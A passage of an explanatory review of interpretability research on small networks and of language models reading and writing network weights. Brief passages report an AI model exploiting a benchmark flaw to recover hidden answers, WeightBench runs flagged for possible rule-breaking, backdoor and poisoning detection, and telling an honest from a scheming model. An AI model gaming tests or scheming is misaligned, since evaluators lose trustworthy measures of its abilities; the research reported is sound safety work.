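| Proof from the coset account | 0% |
| Proof from the new account | 50.4% |

The new proof's guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was nearly 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks where the proof failed and found that many really did work differently. In some, the neurons did not share one direction, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Without these networks, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

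The coset proof's score of zero is weaker evidence because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the proof's worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. More importantly, all 100 networks had the neuron patterns described in both earlier accounts, but only about half used the mechanism in the new account, so having the same neuron patterns did not guarantee that networks used the same mechanism.

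The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often across training runs than another of the same size, a result that had puzzled them. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so their complete circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

### Is there one algorithm underneath?

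In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4.

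A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, so each neuron instead responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. On the clock face, the neighbours of 1 are 0 and 2 at frequency 1, but 6 and 8 at frequency 5. If one neuron narrows the answer to 0, 1 or 2 and another narrows it to 6, 1 or 8, the answer must be 1.

McCracken and colleagues also proved that a network needs few frequencies. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for modulus 113, and 13 for a modulus of a million, to give at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores less than nine-tenths as much as the right one. In their experiments on transformers and simpler networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network trained on modular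 addition relies on a few frequencies too.

This is good evidence that networks of different designs share a strategy. But the shared description leaves out how a network combines its two inputs, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. This affects which input pairs a damaged network gets wrong. With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The separate accounts are therefore better for predicting what a particular network will do, though the unified account better describes what the networks have in common.

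Chughtai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing two forms of universality, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar solutions. In the strong form, every network would learn the same features and circuits, while in the weak form, networks would share general principles but apply them in partly arbitrary ways. Their 50 networks trained on permutations of five objects differed in which representations they learned and how many, which is evidence against the strong form. They proposed matrix multiplication as the general principle, but Stander and colleagues later disputed this, so researchers can agree that networks share something and still misidentify what it is.

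### How much do training runs vary?

Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this variation on a much larger scale. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks from neuroscience: storing bits, comparing two values after a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from movements. Networks trained on the same task reached similar performance, and Huang and Rajan then compared them in three ways:

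- For behaviour, they tested the networks on inputs twice as long as those used in training and measured how much the responses varied.
- For dynamics, they compared how the hidden states changed over time, using a method designed to ignore superficial differences in shape.
- For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weights after matching up the neurons as well as possible.

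The weight measure probably overstates some differences, because matching up the neurons does not correct for the sign flips that tanh allows.

| Change | Variation in weights | Variation in dynamics | Variation in behaviour on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More | Less | Less |
| More learning of new features | More | Less | More |
| Wider network | Less | Less | Less |
| Penalties that favour simpler weights | Less | Less | Less |

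In the second row, the networks rely less on the random features they start with and more on features they develop during training. Their hidden states then become more alike, but their responses to longer inputs diverge. Huang and Rajan suggest this happens because the networks fit the training task too closely. Networks with similar dynamics during training can therefore still behave differently elsewhere.

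Wider networks could well be more alike and still be harder to explain uniquely. Huang and Rajan compared separate networks to measure the effect of width. Méloux and colleagues found more rival explanations in wider networks, but they counted explanations of one network at a time.

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes a network of only two neurons that could learn several solutions to one task, depending on its initial connections. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports that networks trained on one task developed different internal structures, and recommends repeated runs to distinguish the stable parts of a mechanism from those that arise by chance in a single run.

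### From networks to the task

Even if every training run produced the same mechanism, the task might not require it, because the training method could be favouring it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tests this by penalising each new network if its activity resembles that of earlier ones. On standard neuroscience tasks, networks trained the usual way often store information by settling into a steady state. The penalised networks stored it in activity that kept changing, and they sometimes did better under difficult new conditions. Repeating the usual training would probably not have revealed these solutions.

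The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. The clock algorithm is what Craver calls a how-actually model of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but on its own it is only a how-possibly account of modular addition. Training many networks with different designs and settings can show what a kind of training usually produces. A claim about every possible solution needs a mathematical proof, like the one for the carry in binary addition. Modular addition cannot be proved to require circles, because a lookup table with 12,769 entries also does the task for modulus 113.

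### When the network is a model of an animal

Some researchers study small networks to learn about a different system. In *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar fitted networks with one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. These networks often predicted the choices better than classical cognitive models did, and as well as larger networks. Their small size also let Ji-An and colleagues work out how the networks made these predictions.

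A network can predict an animal's choices without making them the way the animal does. Suppose a rat chooses between two levers and keeps a separate value for each. After every trial both values shrink by 10%, and any reward is added to the value of the lever the rat pressed. If the rat's choice depends only on the difference between the two values, a network with one unit can predict it perfectly by storing just that difference, rather than both values as the rat does. After each trial, the network shrinks the difference by 10%, then adds any reward from the left lever or subtracts any reward from the right.

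Ji-An and colleagues use their method to estimate the dimensionality of behaviour. In this example, the behaviour has one dimension even though the rat's memory has two. A tiny network can therefore show the least memory needed to produce the choices, but not how much the animal uses. Fitting the network again from other random starts would not reveal the second dimension, because the recorded choices do not reflect it.

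A new experiment could show whether a rat stores a separate value for each lever or, like the one-unit network, only the difference between them. If a third lever with a known value replaced the right one, a rat that had stored separate values could compare the new lever with the left one. The network could not, because a difference of 2 could mean values of 3 and 1 or of 10 and 8. Recordings from the rat's brain could also show whether some activity tracks each lever's value separately, and changing that activity could show whether the rat uses it. Such evidence would supply the mapping that Kaplan and Craver require.

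## If an AI system can read the weights, is the network understood?

People produced nearly all the explanations described so far, apart from the programs that MIPS extracts automatically. In November, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model can do some of this work. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text. Astra described what some of the networks did, repaired others and wrote new ones, all without a training procedure. The researchers call this weight-space programming.

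In one test, Astra named the game each of four networks had learned to play. In another, it changed 3.5% of the weights in a network that had always failed to drive a simulated car over a ramp, and the car then got over it in all 1,024 trials. Astra also wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air.

The written networks are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra first designed a program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then turned it into weights. This takes skill, but it is not evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the core experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and found that every controller Claude repaired or wrote followed a textbook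 method.

Naming the games is also easier than it sounds. Each network took a 10 × 10 grid as input, with separate labelled sets of cells for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to measure the weights leaving each cell and plotted the result. In the Breakout network, the player's largest weights form a line along the bottom of the grid, where the paddle moves. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the four games from such plots.

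In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested whether Astra could find more than the layout. They trained networks on three other games, including a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action. Without tools, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it and that the network avoids the "do nothing" action. Astra had found which cells matter but not what the network does about them, a distinction that Hu and colleagues insist on.

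### A test with 1,461 problems

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on a much larger scale, using its own benchmark of 210 tasks, WEBench. Some tasks involved creating or modifying a network, and others involved answering a question about an existing one, such as what its largest possible output is. Astra could analyse the weights with Python, but could run a network at most 50 times per attempt and could not fit anything to the network's outputs. Each task came in several versions, usually with different networks, which gave 1,461 scored instances.

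| What determines the right answer | Instances | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 | 448 (100%) |
| The weights and a statistical model stated in the task | 271 | 256 (94%) |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra does not see | 742 | 514 (69%) |
| All | 1,461 | 1,218 (83%) |

The total leaves out 149 failures on instances that nobody has shown to be solvable within the rules. Counting them would lower the pass rate to 76%.

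Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani used a program, not training, to produce many of the networks, which partly explains the perfect score in the first row. Astra passed all 478 instances with networks made this way, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights. In 570 of its passes, Astra didn't run the network and worked only from the weights, the task description and mathematics.

### Trillions of steps without a run

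In one task, a recurrent network with 23 neurons runs without any input, and its four outputs eventually repeat. Astra had to give the exact number of steps after which each output repeats. Each run is limited to 1,024 steps, but the answer can exceed 10 trillion.

These networks contain clocks made from two ReLU neurons, r and p. A clock with a period of P steps follows the rules

new r = ReLU(r + 1 − P p)

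new p = ReLU(r + 3 − P − P p)

At each step, r goes up by 1. When it reaches P − 1, p becomes 1 for a single step, which we call a pulse. The term −P p then returns r to 0. Here are two clocks, with periods of 4 and 6, that both start with r at 2 and p at 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 4: r | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
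| Period 4: p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Period 6: r | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Period 6: p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The clocks first pulse together at step 9. The period-4 clock pulses at steps that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and the period-6 clock at steps that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 6. By the Chinese remainder theorem, two clocks pulse together only if their remainders differ by a multiple of the largest number that divides both periods. Here that number is 2, and the remainders 1 and 3 differ by 2. After step 9, the clocks pulse together every 12 steps, because 12 is the smallest number that both periods divide.

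If the period-6 clock ran one step ahead, it would pulse only at even steps, while the other clock would still pulse only at odd steps. A neuron that needed both pulses at once would then never switch on. Running the network could only show that the neuron had not switched on yet.

Other neurons form counters that pass on one pulse for every m they receive, which makes the period m times as long. In one network, clocks with periods of 152 and 428 meet every 16,264 steps. Their joint pulses go through four counters in a row, which divide by 488, 234, 66 and 220. The last output therefore repeats after

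16,264 × 488 × 234 × 66 × 220 = 26,966,815,349,760 steps

Astra solved all 20 instances of this task without running a network.

A person can check the answer without trusting Astra. The weights are whole numbers multiplied by powers of two, so the network makes no rounding errors. To confirm that a clock works, the checker only has to test three cases, where r is below P − 2, equal to P − 2, and equal to P − 1. The checker must also confirm that the network consists of these clocks and counters, which is tedious with about 650 numbers but not difficult, and then do the remaining arithmetic.

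This is a good explanation by most criteria researchers use. It matches the network at every step, leaves no gaps and predicts the result from the weights. It also answers Craver's what-if questions. For example, if the counter that divides by 66 let every pulse through, the last output would repeat after 408,588,111,360 steps. If one of the two clocks ran a step ahead, the counters would never receive a joint pulse, because both periods are multiples of 4 and the remainders would no longer differ by a multiple of 4.

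The argument is short because the same exact parts appear again and again, as they rarely do in trained networks.

### The same shortcut with and without a proof

Some of Astra's arguments were exact for trained networks too. In one task, it had to combine the final layers of two image classifiers into a smaller network without seeing any photographs. The values entering these layers were never negative, and about 110 of the 128 neurons in each classifier's hidden layer had no negative weights or biases. The sum in such a neuron can't fall below zero for any photograph, so ReLU never changes it. Together, these neurons compute a linear function, which far fewer neurons can reproduce exactly. Astra passed all 70 instances. In most versions of the task, the description mentioned that some neurons had non-negative weights.

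In another merging task, Astra treated neurons as linear without proving that their sums stayed above zero. Half of the retrained neurons did nothing useful on photographs, and in the harder versions the researchers had trained these idle neurons to respond to artificial images. Astra tested its merged networks on its own artificial images, which did not reveal the mistake. As the researchers strengthened the misleading training, the number of passes fell from 10 out of 10 to 7, 3 and then 2. Two short rules that use only the weights solved 29 of the 30 harder cases, so the weights contained enough information to do better.

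Astra often didn't run the network, though doing so might have helped. On instances that depended on unseen data, it failed 41% of the time when it never ran the network and 20% of the time when it did. The two groups contained different tasks, so running the network may not explain the whole difference.

One task comes close to ARC's standard of predicting performance from the weights. Astra had to decide which of ten proposed repairs would bring a damaged image classifier's accuracy to within eight percentage points of the original's. It judged all ten correctly in only 2 of 40 attempts. In the hardest version, it judged 54 of 100 repairs correctly, fewer than the 58 it would have gotten right by rejecting every repair. Astra did much better when it only had to predict whether a change would raise or lower a classifier's recognition of one breed. It passed all 30 scored instances, although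 in 12 of them it may have relied on regularities in how the researchers generated the changes.

The repair task is harder than ARC's in one respect. ARC specifies the distribution of its networks' inputs, whereas accuracy on photographs depends on what photographs look like, which the weights only partly reveal. The best permitted rule that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani know of passes only 12 of the 40 attempts.

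Newer models may already have overcome some of these limits. On 30 instances from tasks where Astra had done badly, Astra passed 13 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29. Choosing tasks on which Astra had done badly exaggerates the improvement, but the successor passed 14 of the 15 instances that depended on unseen photographs, while Astra passed one.

### Correct groups, remembered names

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether a language model gets its answers from the weights or from memory. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of the weights, about 125,000 per network, of several image classifiers. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks.

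Some of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small pictures in ten classes. In its standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 represent vehicles and the other six represent animals. Claude named the collection, and the last layer's weights separate these two groups.

Ahmed then reordered one network's outputs so that the vehicle classes were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, and changed nothing else. Claude again picked out the correct four outputs. But it treated the groups as matching CIFAR-10's standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For example, it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses, which normally occupy those positions.

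Claude made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite images at 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly linked a feature for dark green to one of the outputs, but called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

Ahmed ran the reordering test only once, and acknowledges that tracing 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be infeasible for any reader. Even so, the test separates the claim that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together, which describes something in the network, from the easily confused claim that output 4 means deer. The second claim requires an account of how a picture of a deer leads to that output, and Claude relied on memory instead. Nobody would have noticed if the outputs had stayed in their usual order, because the remembered names would have been right.

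Access to tools does not guarantee a better account. In a WEBench task, Astra had to match a classifier's 12 outputs to cat and dog breeds. It could use Python and run the classifier, but it never ran the classifier and relied mostly on how similar the outputs' weights were. With no names given, it matched all 12 correctly for only one of ten networks.

An early version of this task had a flaw that let Astra recover the random starting weights and work out the hidden answers from them. After the researchers removed the flaw, Astra's passes fell from four out of five to none. The earlier answers were right and took considerable ingenuity to find, but they did not explain how the network recognises a breed.

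Kundu also found that Claude's answers about training data tended to follow its expectations. One experiment used three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. Claude could analyse their weights with Python. In all 15 runs, its answer included the attention head that copies earlier text but named English as the training language.

### What code makes possible

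Willison (2026) argues in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* for distinguishing reading weights without tools from analysing them with code. The best explanations in these studies came from models that could use code.

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in separate sessions, the Breakout network that Astra had written and asked them to translate it into Python. Both models could use Python to analyse the weights, but the instructions told them not to run the network. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. According to both models, two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

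This is stronger evidence than matching outputs alone, because the programs' parts correspond to particular neurons. Programs extracted from weaker Breakout networks also reproduced those networks' mistakes. However, language models wrote all these networks from a plan. Only 815 of the weights in Astra's network are nonzero, whereas a network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights.

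*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five AI models on up to 42 tasks, using networks with about 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The models could use a monitored version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, but could not run a network in the reading tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 for reading networks and 0.86 for writing them from scratch. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74 and 0.83.

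The models did much worse when they had to distinguish difficult changes from impossible ones. For example, editing the weights can stop a network from getting stuck in a loop, but a small edit can't add complex knowledge that the network never learned. The three Claude models scored about 0.5 on these tasks, roughly chance, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. These scores are lower bounds, because runs flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them. They still suggest that a model can identify a network without being able to determine which changes to it are possible.

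Another option is to train a language model specifically to read weights. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) did this with a model that has 3 billion weights and tested it on transformers with about 2,000. At first the model had to calculate the output of a whole transformer block in one pass, and its accuracy stuck at 45%, no better than if it had ignored the block's weights. When it did only the multiplications by the weights and ordinary code did the remaining steps, it reached 99% on new networks. This shows that the model can read weights accurately enough to simulate a network, but a simulation doesn't explain how the network works.

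Kabra and colleagues trained a second version to answer questions about unusual patterns in the weights, and used it to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Given one clean network and one with a backdoor, it would rate the backdoored network as more suspicious about 93% of the time for a standard type of backdoor, and 81% of the time across four types, although it had seen no backdoors in training. But it detects statistical traces that a backdoor leaves, not the backdoor's mechanism.

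Goworek and colleagues found the same limitation in Astra. In all ten runs, it identified which of two language models they had poisoned during training, without running any code. It never found the trigger or described what the trigger did.

### Answers, arguments and certificates

An AI system can give a correct answer about a network, an argument that a person can follow, or a certificate, and none of these guarantees the others. A certificate is evidence that can be checked by a simple procedure, no matter who or what produced it. In the clock network, the number 26,966,815,349,760 is an answer, and the account of the clocks and counters is an argument.

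Astra produced certificates in a task that asked for the largest possible output of a ReLU network with 12 inputs. It removed neurons that duplicated others or could never switch on, which left a much smaller problem. Suppose the smaller problem were to maximize 2x + y, with x at most 1 and x + y at most 1.5. Choosing x = 1 and y = 0.5 gives 2.5. Adding the two limits shows that 2x + y can't exceed 2.5, so this is the maximum. That addition is the certificate, and anyone can check it without knowing how Astra found it. The certificate covers only the smaller problem, so someone still has to check that removing the neurons was valid.

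A certificate of a network's accuracy doesn't have to explain how the network works. The longest proof by Gross and colleagues establishes accuracy by checking every input, and it would work just as well for a network nobody understood.

Conversely, an argument can be easy to follow but wrong. In one WEBench task, Astra had to make a classifier treat two similar breeds as a single class, so it averaged their output weights or used a blend close to the average. But each photograph shows only one of the breeds. If that breed scores 10 and the other 4, the averaged class scores 7 and loses to an unrelated breed that scores 8. Astra's method failed on all ten networks. Taking the larger of each pair of weights worked on eight, and Astra found this rule itself once the researchers told it that the values entering the layer were never negative.

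### Does a person have to understand the explanation?

One view is that a network is understood only when a person understands it. The best reason for this view is that a certificate covers only the property that someone thought to specify. In the largest-output task, the maximum lies on a narrow spike that random inputs miss. A certificate gives the height of the spike, but a person who traced the computation through the neurons might also ask why the spike exists and whether there are others.

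ARC takes the other view, that a checkable explanation is enough even if only a machine can use it. The clock network gives this view some support, because a program could confirm every clock and counter more reliably than a person could, and the explanation would be no worse if nobody read it.

The second view is more convincing, provided that the checks cover the explanation as well as the answer. Unlike a system that had only the number of steps, a system that had identified the clocks and counters could predict what would happen if one of them failed, and someone could test the prediction by altering the network. The explanations of the clock networks and the Breakout network pass this test. Claude's account of the reordered classifier fails because it implies that a picture of a deer would produce a high score at output 4, which stands for automobiles.

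An argument that people could follow may still have been read only by AI systems. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani describe many of Astra's methods as mathematics that a person can verify, and they supply proofs for the main ones. But two other AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the records of 2,088 attempts and described the methods in them. The researchers checked the derivations they took from GPT-6.1 Sol. For many of the other solutions, quite possibly no person has followed the argument.

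## What do small-network studies contribute to understanding large models?

Finding the second-largest number in a list doesn't require a neural network. Researchers study networks trained on such tasks mostly in the hope of learning something about models with billions of weights. Studying these small networks could show that a full explanation is possible, let researchers test their methods, or provide ideas to look for in large models.

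### Showing that an explanation is possible

Reverse-engineering a small network can recover an algorithm that nobody had in mind beforehand. The best-known example is the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues found in their modular-addition network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a person might have used simple carries, and that researchers understood the network's use of sines and cosines only in retrospect.

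Success in understanding small networks is limited evidence about large models. Olah points out that toy networks are easy to understand partly because they avoid the "curse of dimensionality", the exponential growth in the number of possible inputs as inputs get longer. The modular addition task has 12,769 possible inputs, and a computer can run the network on all of them. A language model that reads 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 4,096 has about 10³⁶⁹⁹. Olah hopes that the weights, like a program's code, describe the behaviour without listing it input by input.

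Small networks are also good practice. In April 2026, Bau Lab's *Max of List* gave entrants two transformers, told them that both always find the largest number in a list, and asked them to explain how. In the easier puzzle, each number from 0 to 9 has its own token. In the harder one, numbers go up to 99 and are given as two separate digits, so the network has to combine them. If it compared only the last digits, it would rank 49 above 52.

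### Testing methods on networks with a known answer

It is hard to tell whether a method has explained an ordinary trained network correctly, because there is no known correct explanation to compare against. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released in 2023, avoids this problem by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. If the program counts how often each letter appears, the person who compiled it knows which attention head does the counting, so a method that points to a different head is wrong.

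Compiled weights are unrealistically tidy, since most are zero and the rest form visible patterns. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, uses training to get closer to ordinary networks. It starts from a known program and trains a network until interchange interventions on it give the results expected from the program. It also trains the parts outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. But a person still chose the algorithm, so a method could do well on InterpBench and fail on a network that solves its task in a way nobody would have chosen.

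Toy networks also provide answer keys for parameter decomposition, a family of methods that splits a network's weights into pieces that each do one job. As an example, take a network that must pass three features, a, b and c, through only two numbers and recover them on the other side. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

- a has the direction (1, 0)
- b has the direction (−0.5, 0.87)
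- c has the direction (−0.5, −0.87)

The two middle numbers are the sum of the directions of the features that are on. The network recovers a by computing ReLU(a − b/2 − c/2), and recovers b and c the same way with the letters swapped.

| Features on | Middle numbers | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

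The network is exactly right when one feature is on. When two are on, each comes out at half its value, which does little harm if features rarely occur together.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, summarise the criteria for such a decomposition: the pieces should add up to the original weights, any one input should need only a few of them, and each should be simple. Here the right answer is three pieces, one for each feature. If only b is on, deleting the pieces for a and c changes nothing. Splitting the weights by middle number would produce only two pieces, but b would need both. Because the right pieces are known, researchers can easily see whether a method has found them. Later versions have been applied to small transformers, including GPT-2, where nobody knows the right pieces.

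### Casper's hidden rules

Stephen Casper of MIT objected in 2023 that toy problems favor methods that do not scale. A researcher can often guess how a network might do a simple task and then look for evidence, but few people could guess how a large model drafts a legal argument. To make guessing harder, Casper set two challenges in which entrants had to study a trained network and recover the secret rule it had been trained to use for labelling its inputs.

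Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge, which used an image classifier. The second used a small transformer that reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and answers true or false. Casper marked their answer as solved, but with an asterisk, because they had not written the rule as a program. They had argued that this was not feasible because the network seemed to label each pair by its similarity to nearby pairs.

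A later entrant disagreed. For each value of the first number, the labels follow one of six patterns as the second number rises. When the first number is 30, for example, the answer is false up to 20 and true from 21 onwards. The entrant found neurons that push the answer towards true or false over part of the second number's range. One neuron pushes every answer towards true, and when the first number is 30, a stronger push towards false outweighs it for second numbers up to 20. When the rest of the layer was switched off, four neurons chosen from its 1,024 matched the network's answer for 98.7% of pairs.

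Casper found the case for this structure compelling, but still wanted to know why the network makes its mistakes near the curved boundaries between patterns. He also said that the two solutions described the same process in fairly different ways.

Casper could settle only part of that disagreement. He knew the labelling rule, so he could check whether an entrant had found it. But he did not know the steps by which the trained network approximated the rule, so he had to judge how persuasive each account of them was. Tracr supplies both the rule and the steps, but only because its networks are compiled from programs rather than trained.

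### An idea that began in toy networks

Researchers first demonstrated superposition in trained toy networks much like the one with three features. In that network, a weight of −1/2 connects each feature to each of the other two. These weights, called interference weights, serve no purpose and are a side effect of compressing three features into two numbers.

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a small but real language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights that they trained on English text and code. All 4,096 of its tokens have to pass through the same 256 numbers. They multiplied the matrices along each path to work out how strongly each token, position or learned feature affects every other part of the computation, which gave about 331 million connections.

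One of these connects the token "IN" to the token "utions". It is the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any next token, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Someone who read the weights like a program and assumed the largest mattered most would have started with a mistake.

Some large weights are informative. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text has its strongest connections to pieces of Chinese characters. But because other large weights can mislead, Turner and colleagues also scored connections by how much each changes the output and by whether removing it makes the predictions better or worse. In their sample, the connections with the very largest effects on the output all improved the predictions, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

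Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the network's loss by only about 0.01 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but roughly 100 million connections remained. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the original connections, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit. That is still nearly three times the number of weights in the network. They suspect that the network would look simpler in some other basis, as the recurrent networks in the MIPS study did, but nobody has found one.

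### Do neurons in large models have one job?

If large models relied on superposition as heavily as the toy networks do, their individual neurons should be hard to interpret. For years most researchers believed they were, and trained extra networks to untangle the neurons' activity before studying it. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata audited an open language model with 32 billion weights, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. In a preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of the cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

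Cammarata helped produce the evidence for the older view. One famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. Other neurons seem to expand in small steps to detect related things. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

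In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result at Anthropic by looking at what neurons contribute to the output (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron responds to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and also to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

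The two findings are consistent with the study of interference weights, because the connection from "IN" to "utions" doesn't pass through any neuron. Every neuron in a network could have a clear function even if many of the connections between the network's parts were misleading.

Identifying what individual neurons do is also only a start. ARC can interpret five neurons of its 432-weight network but cannot explain the whole network, and the permutation networks had matching neurons but did not all share a mechanism. Some experts have broader doubts. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

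The amount to read also grows with model size. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that a model was using for a given token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models of different sizes needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

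### Ambitious or pragmatic?

Researchers who agree about most of this evidence still disagree about what to work on. ARC thinks that people who want full understanding have put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. It adds that explaining the small networks in AlgZoo is practically a prerequisite for explaining large language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks.

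Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends full understanding as a goal in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. Gao compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and understanding its mechanism to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. This matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is scheming. Gao also expects future AI to differ from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

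Gao thinks progress is measurable without an exact definition of full understanding. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and make them stricter over time. In 2022, an account of one simple behaviour in a language model needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly concedes, because the group trained its models to be easier to interpret. Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable GPT-1, from which researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

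One reply to Gao's post calls the goal unattainable because nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. Weaker arguments are also difficult in practice, because some parts of a model take over when others fail, and some attention heads make the right answer less likely.

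Nanda now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and he and Chughtai helped write the case for the pragmatic programme in December 2025. In it, Smith and colleagues say they were disappointed by how little ambitious work had achieved. They want each project to have a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help make advanced AI safe, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it. The proxy can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do.

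The researchers emphasize proxies because of their experience with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activity as a long list of features with few active at once. In 2024 they spent months making the rewritten activity more accurate, but learned little about whether it was useful. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built from these features would stay more accurate on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false.

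They think toy networks, and even GPT-2, are so artificial that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks of those models. They would still support such projects, but hold them to a higher standard. Their claim is about what the next researcher should do. They don't ask anyone to stop reverse engineering, and they grant that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. A companion post from Google DeepMind states more bluntly that significant impact does not require near-complete understanding.

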